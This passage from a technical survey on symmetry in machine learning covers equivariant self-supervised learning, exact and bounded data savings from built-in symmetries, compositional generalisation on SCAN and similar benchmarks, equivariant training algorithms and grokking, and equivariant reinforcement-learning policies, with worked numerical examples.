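| ContextSSL | 80.4% | 0.74 |
| seq-JEPA, one view | 84.1% | 0.65 |
| seq-JEPA, trained on three views and tested on five | 87.4% | 0.71 |
| seq-JEPA without the rotations as input | 86.1% | 0.29 |

The earlier methods had either good accuracy or a good rotation score. The five-view version of seq-JEPA has an advantage in classification because it receives views of the object from more sides. The one-view version is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy is close to the best of the earlier methods, and its rotation score is twice EquiMod's.

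Dividing the features doesn't always help. When Dangovski and colleagues made half of their features invariant to quarter turns and the other half sensitive to them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.3%, lower than when they made all the features sensitive or imposed neither requirement. But they tested only one task, and it didn't require the two kinds of information to be separate.

Methods differ in how strictly they separate the invariant and equivariant parts of a representation. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) divides the features of each image patch and trains the equivariant part by using it to reconstruct transformed images. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) argues against complete separation because each kind of information helps determine the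 other. For example, information about what an object is helps determine which side of it is lit. Its method shares some components between the two objectives and keeps others specific to each, which improved results on later tasks.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, separate equivariance and invariance by depth. They found that encouraging equivariance in later layers made the features more equivariant but lowered the accuracy of classifiers trained on them. So they encourage it only at an intermediate layer, where the network still has a separate feature for each patch of the image, and keep the invariance objective at the end of the network. A quarter turn of the image should rearrange these patch features, so φ, the corresponding change in the features, is a known permutation that the network doesn't have to learn.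 Cropping can't be undone, so they leave it out of the equivariance objective.

The method raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.84 percentage points over the same network without it and increased computation by less than 1%. The standard score for locating objects in photographs, a task that requires information about position, rose more, by 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues also made two earlier methods, EquiMod and AugSelf, more accurate by moving their equivariance objective from the final features to an intermediate layer.

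## How much data the right symmetry saves

In the modular addition example, a learner that knew φ needed one example instead of an average of 219. These counts assumed perfect labels and a learner that had to be certain of every entry. Real labels contain noise, and people usually judge a predictor by its average error, so the saving from a symmetry becomes a reduction in test error at a given number of examples. Researchers have an exact formula for this reduction in linear models and have proved weaker results for other models.

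### Splitting a predictor in two

*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) starts from group averaging, which turns any predictor f into an equivariant predictor f̄. Let f⊥ = f − f̄. Averaging doesn't change f̄, because f̄ is already equivariant, so the average of f⊥ is f̄ − f̄ = 0. Every predictor is therefore the sum of an equivariant part and a part that averages to zero.

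For example, averaging the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (4, 7) over swaps gave the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (3, 4). Subtracting this average from the original leaves the matrix with rows (−3, −1) and (1, 3). Swapping both the inputs and the outputs of this difference reverses every sign, so the difference and its swapped copy sum to zero.

The two parts are also *orthogonal*. If s is equivariant and a averages to zero, then the dot product s(X)·a(X) is zero on average over random inputs X. The proof assumes that transforming a random input by any g leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, and that φ(g) preserves lengths and angles, as rotations and permutations do. Writing E for the average over random inputs,

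E[s(X)·a(X)] = E[s(g·X)·a(g·X)] = E[φ(g)s(X)·a(g·X)] = E[s(X)·φ(g)⁻¹a(g·X)].

The first step uses the distribution of inputs, the second uses the equivariance of s, and the third holds because φ(g) preserves dot products. These equalities hold for every g, so we can average the last expression over the group. Averaging replaces φ(g)⁻¹a(g·X) with the group average of a, which is zero.

Now suppose that each label is f*(X) plus independent noise with mean zero, and that the true function f* is equivariant. Then f* − f̄ is equivariant too, so it is orthogonal to f⊥, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

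E|f*(X) − f(X)|² = E|f*(X) − f̄(X)|² + E|f⊥(X)|².

The noise adds the same amount to the test errors of f and f̄. Averaging therefore lowers the squared test error by exactly E|f⊥(X)|², the average squared size of the part it removes. This holds for any predictor, however it was trained.

In the example with two numbers, suppose the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared output of a matrix is then the sum of its squared entries. For the part of the matrix that averaging removes, this sum is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, so averaging lowers the error by 20. If the true function returns its input unchanged, the error is 0 + 4 + 16 + 36 = 56 before averaging and 4 × 9 = 36 after. A different equivariant true function would change both errors but not the difference between them.

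Averaging can increase the error when the assumption about the inputs fails. Elesedy (2025) gives an example from Zaidi in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Machine Learning*, where the only inputs are −1 and 1 and the group swaps them. The two parts are orthogonal only if both inputs are equally likely. Suppose the correct answer is 1 for both inputs, but a model returns 1 for the input 1 and 0 for the input −1. Averaging the model over the group gives 0.5 for both. If the inputs are equally likely, this lowers the squared error from 0.5 to 0.25. If the input is 1 90% of the time, it raises the error from 0.1 to 0.25, because it mixes a common right answer with a rare wrong one. Averaging over rotations can do similar harm on photographs that are nearly always upright, even though turning a photograph doesn't change what it shows.

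Practitioners often use *test-time augmentation*, averaging a classifier's predictions over several randomly transformed copies of each test image. This average approximates f̄, so the theorem may help explain why the method raises accuracy. Elesedy warns that the theorem fits this practice imperfectly, because these systems average class probabilities and are scored by accuracy, not squared error.

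### The exact gain for least squares

The gain from averaging depends on how large f⊥ is after training. Elesedy and Zaidi calculated its expected squared size for *least squares*, in which a model multiplies d inputs by a matrix W to predict k outputs, and training picks the W with the smallest squared error on n examples. They assume that the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, that each output has independent noise of variance σ², and that the true matrix is equivariant. If n is greater than d + 1, averaging the fitted matrix lowers the expected test error by

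σ²(dk − m)/(n − d − 1),

where m is the number of free weights in an equivariant matrix, which the character formula gives.

The dk entries of W can be treated as coordinates in a space with dk dimensions. Noise in the labels moves the fitted matrix away from the true one. With normal inputs, this error is equally large on average in every direction, and each direction adds σ²/(n − d − 1) to the expected test error. Averaging projects the fitted matrix orthogonally onto the m-dimensional subspace of equivariant matrices, which removes the error in the other dk − m directions. The true matrix is equivariant, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

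Elesedy and Zaidi give two extreme cases for a single invariant output. If the output is invariant to every reordering of the d inputs, all the weights must be equal, so averaging removes the error in d − 1 directions. If it is invariant only to flipping the sign of the first input, that input's weight must be zero, so averaging removes the error in one direction. With ten inputs, 100 examples and σ² = 1, the gain is 9/89 ≈ 0.10 for reordering and 1/89 ≈ 0.011 for the sign flip.

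A larger symmetry group does not always save more data. A weighted sum of ten numbers that is invariant to the ten cyclic shifts is also invariant to all 3,628,800 reorderings, so the smaller group saves as much data as the larger one.

### Ten numbers in, ten numbers out

Suppose the true map is linear, with ten inputs and ten outputs, and reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. Its matrix must then have the form aI + b11ᵀ. Let a = 1, so each output is the matching input plus b times the sum of all the inputs. There are 100 examples, and the inputs and the noise all have variance 1. The *excess error* is the test error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable.

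An unconstrained matrix has 100 free weights, so its expected excess error is 100/(n − 11), which is 100/89 ≈ 1.12 at n = 100. Averaging leaves 2 free weights and an excess error of 2/89 ≈ 0.022. In this case, the unconstrained model would need n = 4,461 to do as well, or about 45 times as much data.

Now suppose someone imposes invariance instead. Reordering the inputs must leave every output unchanged, so each output must be a multiple of the sum of the inputs, which gives ten free weights. Noise adds only 10/89 ≈ 0.11 to the error. But each true output contains its own input, and an invariant matrix can at best replace that input with the average of all ten. This leaves an error of 0.9 per output, or 9 in total, so the excess error is about 9.11. More data can't remove the 9, because no invariant matrix is closer to the true one.

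| What the model assumes | Free weights | Error from excluding the target | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Each output ignores the order of the other nine inputs | 20 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Equivariance | 2 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Invariance | 10 | 9 | 0.11 |

Equivariance beats invariance here mainly because invariance excludes the target. Equivariance also has a smaller error from noise, because it makes the outputs share weights. In the second row of the table, each output only has to treat the other nine inputs alike, so it needs one weight for its own input and one for the rest, which makes 20 weights for ten outputs. Equivariance also requires all ten outputs to use the same two weights. Each example then provides ten noisy measurements of the same two numbers, instead of one measurement for each of ten separate pairs.

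This sharing helps even when invariance is correct. If a = 0, every output is b times the total, so the true matrix is both invariant and equivariant. A model constrained only to be invariant must still fit a separate multiple of the total for each of the ten outputs, which gives an excess error of 10/89 ≈ 0.11. An equivariant model has an excess error of 2/89, as before. Imposing both conditions leaves one weight and an excess error of 1/89.

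### Averaging afterwards and fitting with the constraint

The formula compares a fitted matrix with its own average. A designer would more often build the constraint into the model and fit only the free weights, which can work better. In the example with ten inputs and ten outputs, fitting a and b directly gives an expected excess error of

1/(n − 2) + 9/(9n − 2).

The first term comes from predicting the average of the ten outputs, and the second from predicting how each output differs from that average. The table compares the three approaches for a = 1 and b = 0.

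| Examples | Unconstrained | Averaged after fitting | Two weights fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.5 | 2.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

Averaging afterwards is nearly as good as fitting with the constraint when there is plenty of data, but much worse when there is little. Elesedy notes that the formula is still a lower bound on the gain for any predictor that does at least as well on average as f̄. The directly fitted model meets this condition in every row.

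With five examples and ten inputs, many matrices fit the training data perfectly. Elesedy and Zaidi assume that training picks the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum, as gradient descent does for linear models of this kind. Their formula then has an extra term that doesn't depend on noise. Even with perfect labels, the unconstrained model has an expected error of 5, because five examples cover only five of the ten directions in which the inputs can vary. Averaging lowers the error to about 2.55. Fitting the two weights directly would remove it with just one example. Dividing the difference between two outputs by the difference between the matching inputs gives a, and the sum of the outputs then gives b, unless the inputs are all equal or add up to zero.

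The error of 100 with twelve examples arises instead because the number of examples is close to the number of inputs. The model then has barely enough freedom to fit the noise, and fitting it can require very large weights. With 9 to 11 examples, the expected error of the unconstrained model is infinite. This is *double descent*, in which test error rises to a peak and then falls. An equivariant model with two weights has no such peak near n = 10.

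### Kernel regression

*Kernel regression* can learn nonlinear functions. It predicts the label of a new input from a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, and the choice of similarity function determines what it can learn. A penalty ρ discourages complicated fits. Elesedy (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods*, proved a lower bound on the gain from averaging such a predictor when the true function is invariant. Elesedy's thesis corrects one term of the original result. The part of the bound that comes from noise is

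σ²D/(√n M + ρ/√n)².

Here M is the largest similarity any input has with itself. D is the average squared difference between the similarity of two inputs and the same similarity averaged over all transformations of one of them. D has the same role as the number of deleted directions in least squares. If the labels are noisy and the similarity function isn't already invariant, the gain is positive for any number of examples.

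The guaranteed gain can be much smaller than the actual gain. Suppose the inputs are lists of ten numbers on a sphere of radius 1, the similarity is the dot product, and the group contains all reorderings. Then D = 1/10 − 1/100 = 0.09. With 100 examples, ρ = 1 and unit noise, the bound guarantees a gain of about 0.0009. In the similar least-squares problem with normal inputs and no penalty, the exact gain was 0.10. Elesedy expects that the bound's constants could be improved but that its 1/n rate of decrease is correct.

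Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, compared learning rates instead of single predictors. They proved that the expected excess error of kernel regression with a built-in invariance is at most proportional to

(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + q/2)),

where s measures how smooth the true function is, and V and q are the volume and dimension of the space of orbits. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate for all invariant functions of that smoothness. The formula reflects the idea that learning a smooth function requires examples throughout the input space, while an invariant function requires only examples throughout the space of orbits.

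A finite group G leaves the dimension unchanged and divides the volume V by |G|, the number of its elements, provided that each element other than the identity moves some input. Dividing V by |G| changes the formula in the same way as multiplying n by |G|, so n examples with the symmetry give the same error as n|G| examples without it. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem requires s to be greater than q/2, so the exponent is between ½ and 1. By this formula, a group of four rotations therefore reduces the error by a factor between 2 and 4.

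A continuous group can also lower the dimension q. For example, a quantity on the Earth's surface that doesn't change under rotations about the Earth's axis depends only on latitude, so q falls from 2 to 1. If s = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, and a hundred times as much data divides the error by about 40 instead of 22. The benefit of lowering the dimension therefore grows with the amount of data, whereas a finite group has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor.

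In general, q is the dimension of the input space, minus the dimension of the group, plus the dimension of the smallest stabiliser. The rotations of the sphere form a group of dimension 3, and those that fix a given point form a group of dimension 1. So q = 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, as expected, because the whole sphere is a single orbit, so only constant functions are invariant. For ten points in space, Tahmasebi and Jegelka find that invariance to shifts and rotations lowers the dimension from 30 to 24, and that invariance to renumbering multiplies the effective number of examples by 3,628,800.

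Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) studied finite groups acting on spheres in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*. They found that the multiplier approaches the size of the group only as the number of examples grows, so a factor of several million should not be expected in practice. A small data set is enough to learn only the coarse features of a function, such as its low-degree polynomial terms, and invariance rules out a smaller share of those. Ten variables have ten independent terms of degree 1, and only one combination of them stays the same when the variables are reordered. At degree 2, 2 out of 55 remain, and at degree 10, 42 out of 92,378 remain, or about one in 2,200. The fraction gets close to one in 3,628,800 only at much higher degrees. For a roughly linear function of ten numbers, the symmetry should remove about nine tenths of the error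 from noise, as in least squares.

These theorems about kernel regression all concern invariant functions. Equivariance may save about as much data for functions of a list, because a single function h computes each output from the matching input and the other inputs, ignoring the order of the others. With ten items, h is invariant to 9! = 362,880 reorderings, and every example provides ten input–output pairs for learning h. If those pairs were independent, the combined factor would again be 10 × 362,880 = 3,628,800. This is only a rough argument, because all ten pairs contain the same numbers and so aren't independent.

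### Bounds for neural networks

Most theorems about neural networks give upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error. Suppose one theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 40% on new inputs for an unconstrained network, and another guarantees at most 20% for an invariant network. Both networks could still have an error rate of 10%. Elesedy and Zaidi point out that ordinary training might tend to produce nearly symmetric networks anyway, in which case building in the symmetry would add little, however much it improved the bound. Their own theorem for least squares proves a *strict gain* because it directly compares the errors with and without the symmetry.

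Upper bounds can still help to separate the effects of different design choices. A convolutional layer usually combines equivariance, weight sharing and filters that cover only a small patch of the input. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, examined these three properties in networks that apply one convolution over a group, a nonlinear function, a pooling step such as averaging over positions, and a final weighted sum. With high probability, the test error exceeds the training error by at most

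2buw/√n

plus a term that depends only on n and the chosen level of confidence. The numbers b, u and w are limits on the sizes of the inputs, the final weights and the filters, where size means the square root of the sum of squares. Behboodi and Cesa also found data for which the standard complexity measure behind this bound really is of order buw/√n, so their method can't give a much better result without further assumptions.

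The same bound holds for some layers that reuse weights without being equivariant, though not for all forms of weight sharing. For example, if the weights in a circulant matrix are scrambled differently in each row, the layer is no longer equivariant to shifts, but the bound still holds because each row uses every weight exactly once.

Equivariance can still help, because the bound limits only the gap between training error and test error and assumes nothing about symmetry in the data. A scrambled layer may be unable to represent the true function, and then both errors are high. The invariant model had this problem in the example with ten inputs and ten outputs. An equivariant layer reuses its weights in a pattern that the task's symmetry allows.

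Small filters improve the bound further, on top of the saving from equivariance or weight sharing. If each input value appears in at most r patches, the main term shrinks by a factor of √(r/|G|). For a ring of 100 positions and filters that cover nine of them, the factor is √0.09 = 0.3. With full-length filters, it would take about 11 times as many examples to make the main term this small.

But filters can't be both very short and very smooth. By the uncertainty principle, a filter on 100 positions that uses only five frequencies must have at least 20 nonzero entries, so the factor is √0.2 ≈ 0.45 at best.

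Behboodi and Cesa tested the bound on rotated digits and on small photographs, using groups of up to 64 rotations and reflections. For networks with larger groups, both the bound and the gap between training and test error were smaller. Restricting the filters to low frequencies also reduced the gap, but it often lowered test accuracy because the networks fitted the training data less well. A small gap alone therefore doesn't show that a constraint helps.

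When Behboodi and Cesa extended their bound to L hidden layers, it gained a factor of |G| raised to the power (L − 1)/2. For three hidden layers and a group of 64 elements, that factor is 64. A larger group therefore makes the bound worse, even though larger groups did better in the experiments with one hidden layer. Behboodi and Cesa consider bounds of this type unreliable for deep networks. An earlier bound for deep networks, from Behboodi, Cesa and Cohen's *A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks* (2022), generally improves as the group grows. They derived it by splitting each layer into irreducible representations. They also note that in a network of fixed size, a larger group leaves fewer free weights and may make the network unable to fit the task.

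The saving also depends on the data. Zhu, An and Huang (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, measure it by the smallest number of training examples from which the transformations can recreate the rest. If 1,000 photographs show 100 objects from ten angles each, and the transformations include changes of angle, 100 photographs are enough. Their upper bound on the complexity of invariant models is proportional to the square root of the fraction of examples needed. Here that square root is √(100/1,000) ≈ 0.32, compared with 1 if no photograph can be recreated from another.

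In most real data sets, no image is an exact transformed copy of another, so the count equals n. Zhu and colleagues therefore also allow approximate copies, for models whose outputs change gradually with their inputs. In their experiments, changes of viewpoint gave the smallest count for a collection of 3D objects, and cropping gave the smallest for the other image sets. Transformations with smaller counts tended to produce smaller gaps between training and test error. Practitioners can therefore use the count to compare candidate transformations before training a network on each.

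### When there is little to gain

Building in a correct symmetry may not be worth the effort when there is enough data, because an unconstrained model then has little error that the symmetry could remove. In the example with ten inputs and ten outputs, the noise alone contributes 10 to the test error. With 100 examples, equivariance lowers the total from 11.12 to 10.02. With 10,000 examples, it lowers the total from 10.0100 to 10.0002, which would be hard to detect.

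Low noise also makes the gain small if there are at least as many examples as inputs. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise in each output from 1 to 0.1 makes the gain 100 times smaller, and without noise least squares recovers the true matrix exactly. In kernel regression, and in least squares with fewer examples than inputs, a gain can remain even when the labels have no noise.

A symmetry may also rule out very little. Symmetry under flipping the sign of one input removed only a tenth of the error from noise for a function of ten inputs, and it would remove only a thousandth for a function of a thousand inputs. Small groups often rule out little, but the number of directions a symmetry removes is a better guide to how much it helps than the number of elements in its group.

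Finally, the model may already have the symmetry. Every linear map satisfies W(−x) = −Wx, so if the true function changes sign with its input, building that symmetry into a linear model gains nothing. It could help a neural network that lacks the symmetry. An unconstrained model can also learn a symmetry from examples, which makes f⊥ small. But Elesedy proved that kernel regression with noisy labels never learns an invariance completely from a finite number of examples unless its similarity function already has that invariance.

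Estimating the gain from averaging a trained model requires no new labels, because f⊥(x) = f(x) − f̄(x) depends only on the model and the input. If the average squared size of f⊥ on new inputs is 0.01, averaging will lower the squared test error by 0.01, provided the symmetry is correct and the inputs are equally likely in every pose.

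## Predicting labels and combinations absent from the training data

Besides lowering the error on familiar labels, equivariance can give the right answer for a label that never occurs in the training data, because it relates inputs with different labels. Suppose a classifier must report whether an arrow in a picture points north, west, south or east, and no training picture shows an arrow pointing east. Turning a picture of a north-pointing arrow counterclockwise by 270 degrees makes the arrow point east. An equivariant model that labels the original "north" must label the turned picture "east", because φ(270°) sends "north" to "east". Invariance can only copy a training label to other inputs in the same orbit, so it never gives a reason to predict "east".

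This requires φ, which the designer usually supplies but a learner can sometimes infer. Suppose the training pictures show only that a quarter turn changes "north" to "west" and "west" to "south". If φ(quarter turn) permutes the four labels, it must send "south" and "east" to "north" and "east" in some order. If it left "east" unchanged, the other three labels would form a cycle, and four quarter turns would change "north" to "west", when they should change nothing. The quarter turn must therefore send "south" to "east" and "east" to "north", even though no training example is labelled "east".

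The test input must also lie in the orbit of a training input. Turning a thin arrow never produces a thick one, so if every training arrow is thin, the predicted label for a thick arrow depends on how the rest of the model generalises.

Finally, the model must be able to output the new label. A standard classifier computes each class's score with separate weights, and if no example belongs to a class, training only lowers that class's score. An equivariant classifier shares weights between the four directions, so examples labeled with the other three also train the score for "east".

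### Swapping verbs in SCAN

In language, the transformation can be swapping one word for another. In SCAN, a test Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, a model translates simple English commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump left after walk" becomes WALK LTURN JUMP. In one version of the test, the training data contain "jump" only as a command on its own, while "walk", "look" and "run" appear in commands of every kind. The test commands combine "jump" with other words, as in "jump twice". The best of Lake and Baroni's ordinary recurrent networks got about 1% of these commands right.

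Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* that this ability to combine known words in new ways is a form of equivariance. They built a recurrent network from equivariant parts, using the group of four cyclic shifts of the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump". The output transformation φ shifts WALK, LOOK, RUN and JUMP in the same way. A network that translates "walk twice" as WALK WALK must then translate "jump twice" as JUMP JUMP. Their network's accuracy on the held-out verb was 99.1%.

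The comparison with ordinary networks somewhat favors the equivariant network, because its φ specifies which words are verbs and which action belongs to each. With this φ, the network doesn't need the training example that pairs "jump" with JUMP.

In *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, White and Cotterell (2022) examined how far such a network can generalise from one command. The shift applies to all the verbs in a command at once, so "walk after run" determines the translations of "look after jump", "run after walk" and "jump after look". These four commands, including the original, form one orbit of the 16 commands of the form "verb after verb". The other 12 form three more orbits, and the network needs an example from each, which the SCAN training data provide. For instance, "jump after run" is a shifted copy of "look after walk", which contains no held-out verb.

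White and Cotterell designed a network that can generalise from one example to all 16 commands that differ only in their two verbs. For each output word, an aligner finds the input word it depends on, and a translator turns that input word into an action. The aligner receives only the class of each word, such as "verb", so it is invariant to swapping verbs, while the translator is equivariant. Once training has made the alignments nearly certain, replacing one verb changes only the matching action, and the two verbs can vary independently. White and Cotterell tested this on the 16 commands. Early in training, the commands fell into four sets of four, and the network gave the same probability to the correct translation of each command in a set. Later, the correct translations of all 16 had the same probability.

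| Accuracy on SCAN | Held-out verb | Held-out "around right" | Longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | 99.1% | 92.0% | 15.9% |
| White and Cotterell | 100% | 100% | 28.5% |

For the held-out phrase "around right", both networks use a two-element group that swaps left and right. The last column shows a version of the test that trains on commands with short outputs and tests on commands with longer ones. Word swaps don't help much there because they never change the length of an output, so no test command lies in the orbit of a training command. SCAN can also be solved without equivariance. White and Cotterell report that a memory-augmented network by Liu and colleagues, trained with reinforcement learning, reached 100% on every version, including the one with longer outputs.

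The groups in this work have stayed small. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023), which fine-tunes pretrained models to be equivariant, and *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025), which reuses Gordon and colleagues' network, both extend the SCAN group to eight elements. White and Cotterell see a key limitation in having to specify the group in advance, since real language has no ready list of interchangeable words.

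### Finding the swaps in the data

Akyürek and Andreas (2022), in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, proposed a way to find interchangeable words automatically. Their method uses a *lexicon*, which assigns a type to each symbol and records which symbols correspond in meaning. For questions about pictures, "yellow" and "green" have the same type, and each corresponds to a colour in the picture. If whether an answer is correct depends only on these types and correspondences, then any replacement of symbols that preserves both turns a correct example into another correct example.

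The replacement has to be a swap. Suppose a picture shows one yellow and one green object, and the question "How many yellow objects?" has the label 1. Swapping yellow and green in both the picture and the question leaves one object of each color, and the answer to the new question, "How many green objects?", is still 1. Changing yellow to green but leaving green unchanged gives two green objects, so the correct answer becomes 2 and the old label is wrong.

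To build the lexicon, Akyürek and Andreas use a statistical method from machine translation that finds which words tend to occur with which symbols in the picture or logical formula. They give two words the same type if both appear in the same context, or if a chain of such words links them. They then swap matching symbols to create extra training examples for ordinary recurrent networks and transformers. With these examples, the models got the best results at the time on CLEVR-CoGenT, which asks questions about pictures with combinations of shape and colour missing from training. On COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical formulas, they did about as well as specialised architectures.

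The method doesn't require knowledge of the grammar or a lexicon entry for every word. But because it exchanges only single symbols, it can't create examples longer than those in the training data, and neither can the verb shifts in SCAN.

### Missing combinations of labels

Sometimes every label occurs in the training data but some combinations do not. For example, a data set might contain digits in five colours, with all ten digits in red but only zeros in blue. Zhang and colleagues call this problem *combination shift*. A blue 4 is absent from the training data, but it can be made by recolouring a red 4, which leaves the digit label unchanged, or by changing the digit in a picture of a blue 0, which changes the label from 0 to 4.

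Zhang and colleagues require that changing the colour and then the digit have the same effect as changing the digit and then the colour. Every combined change therefore splits into a colour change and a digit change. With five cyclic shifts of the colours and ten of the digits, a model needs to learn at most 15 transformations instead of 50.

We know how these transformations change the labels, but usually not how they change the pictures. Zhang and colleagues' method, EDT, trains networks to perform them. One network might learn to turn red zeros into blue zeros, and then turn a red 4 into a blue 4 to make a new training example. Extra penalties discourage results that depend on whether the colour or the digit is changed first, and results that break the rules for combining changes of one kind. The method assumes that a colour change learned on zeros also works on other digits.

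Zhang and colleagues tested EDT on handwritten digits in five colours, with no combination of digit and colour appearing in both the training and test data. They compared it with ordinary training, with four methods that encourage colour-invariant features or predictions, and with MixStyle, which mixes the visual styles of training images.

| Combinations in training | Ordinary training | Best invariance method | MixStyle | EDT |
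|---|---|---|---|---|
| All red digits, and zeros in every colour (14 of 50) | 56.7% | 82.3% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Three digits in each colour (15 of 50) | 47.1% | 49.7% | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| Random choice (45 of 50) | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.2% |

The invariance methods have weak results even though the correct digit label is invariant to colour. One reason is that some of them make the features of differently coloured pictures follow the same distribution. If the red pictures show ten digits and the blue ones only zeros, features that distinguish the digits *should* have different distributions for the two colours.

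MixStyle did nearly as well as EDT here because colour is a matter of style. It barely helped on dSprites, a set of simple pictures that vary in shape, size, angle and position. The error in recognising shapes was 60.8% with ordinary training and 59.9% with MixStyle. EDT reduced it to 14.4% without the penalties for order and composition, and to 4.6% with them. The drop from 14.4% to 4.6% is the best evidence that the algebra itself helps, since both versions of EDT learn transformations and train on the new pictures.

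### Equivariant learning algorithms

Equivariance can also be a property of the training procedure. A *learning algorithm* A takes a set D of training examples and returns a predictor A(D). Write gD for the training set in which every pair (x, y) has become (g·x, φ(g)y). The algorithm is equivariant if

A(gD)(g·x) = φ(g) A(D)(x) for every g, D and x.

Transforming all the training data and then training must give the same predictor as training first and then transforming the predictor. If the algorithm uses random numbers, such as random initial weights, the two predictors need only have the same distribution.

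An equivariant learning algorithm can return a predictor that isn't equivariant. For example, suppose an algorithm labels each point on a map with the label of the nearest training point. Rotating all the training points rotates the whole pattern of predictions, so the algorithm is equivariant. But the pattern for a single training set usually has no rotational symmetry. Because the algorithm is equivariant, it learns a pattern and its rotated copies equally well.

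That lack of preference can make a task harder. In modular addition, which needed only one example with the right φ, a network usually has a separate input for each possible value of a and of b, and a separate output for each possible sum. If its initial weights are random and independent, nothing in the network indicates that 3 comes between 2 and 4. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent on such a two-layer network is equivariant to renaming the values of a, the values of b and the sums independently. The network therefore learns the addition table exactly as well, on average, as a table with its rows, columns and labels scrambled.

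Early in training, a network often behaves approximately like kernel regression, and its initial weights determine the similarity function. Mohamadi and colleagues show that kernel regression is equivariant to renaming only if renaming leaves the similarity function unchanged. In that case, the similarity of two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) can depend only on whether a = a′ and whether b = b′, so the model ranks the possible labels for an unseen pair by adding a score from the pair's row of the table to one from its column.

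In an addition table, every label appears exactly once in each row and column, so the scores can do little more than rule out labels that have already appeared. On the seven-day cycle, three known labels in a cell's row and three in its column leave one to four candidates. The learner needs a large part of the table to narrow the choice in every cell. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that for addition modulo p, an equivariant kernel method trained on less than a fixed fraction of the p² possible examples has an expected squared error at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. The theorem doesn't determine how many labels the method gets right, because a model can have a large squared error and still give the correct label the highest score.

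Networks trained on modular addition often show *grokking*, in which they fit their training examples early but predict new ones correctly only much later. The lower bound may explain this delay, because it stops applying once training changes the network's similarity function. Mohamadi and colleagues found that this function barely changed until the network had fitted the training data, and then changed drastically. They prove that certain networks that fit the training data with small weights can then generalise from about p^(5/3) examples, apart from logarithmic factors. The required fraction of the table therefore halves when p becomes eight times as large. Starting with much smaller weights nearly eliminated the delay between fitting and generalising, but it also slowed training.

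Gradient descent remains equivariant to renaming, so the network would eventually learn a scrambled addition table just as well. The algorithm's equivariance is therefore an obstacle only when the similarity function is fixed in advance. A network that learns the whole table correctly is also equivariant to the shifts of a and b, although nobody built φ into it.

An equivariant algorithm returns an equivariant predictor if the training data have the same symmetry. When gD = D, the definition of an equivariant algorithm becomes A(D)(g·x) = φ(g)A(D)(x). With random initial weights, this holds only on average over those weights, unless they have the symmetry as well.

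Language models, for example, process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) shows that if all the tokens are renamed and a model's input and output weights are rearranged to match, its predictions are the same apart from the renaming. But this compares two models with different weights, and a single trained model can still treat two tokens very differently. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives conditions under which renaming the tokens only renames a model's predictions, even with its weights unchanged. If the task and the initial weights treat all tokens alike, an idealised form of gradient descent keeps the weights that way throughout training.

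*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) connects this symmetry with the ability to handle unseen tokens. In one task, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and return the token that followed it. The sequence "a b … a" should continue with b, and "u v … u" with v. A model that relies only on which tokens match can complete the second sequence even if u and v never appeared in training.

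A task allows fewer renamings if it requires the model to remember fixed pairs of associated tokens, because a renaming must turn every such pair into another. Musat and colleagues prove that for a broad class of these tasks, transformer weights that start in a small family described by a handful of numbers stay in it during training. In experiments, weights that start outside the family move toward it, but the proof does not cover this case.

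### Policies that change with the state

An equivariant model can also choose actions that never occur in its training data. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state, and its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Suppose a cart must keep a pole upright by pushing left when the pole leans left, and pushing right just as hard when the pole leans right by the same amount. An equivariant policy trained only on poles that lean left would therefore push right when the pole leans right.

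The *value* of a state is the expected total reward from that state under the best policy. Suppose that mirroring both the state and the action changes neither the rewards nor the probabilities of what happens next, apart from mirroring the next state. Every plan from a state s then has a mirrored plan from the mirrored state g·s, with the same expected reward. The best total is therefore the same from both states, and if a is the best action in s, then g·a is the best action in g·s:

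V(g·s) = V(s) and π(g·s) = g·π(s),

where V is the value and π is the best policy. The value is invariant and the policy is equivariant.

The equation for the policy assumes that each state has only one best action. If a robot faces an obstacle directly ahead and the scene is symmetric under left-right reflection, steering left and right may be equally good. By the stabiliser condition, an equivariant policy that always returns a single action can't steer to either side, so it must drive straight at the obstacle. A policy that returns probabilities can be equivariant and still avoid the obstacle by giving each side a probability of one half.

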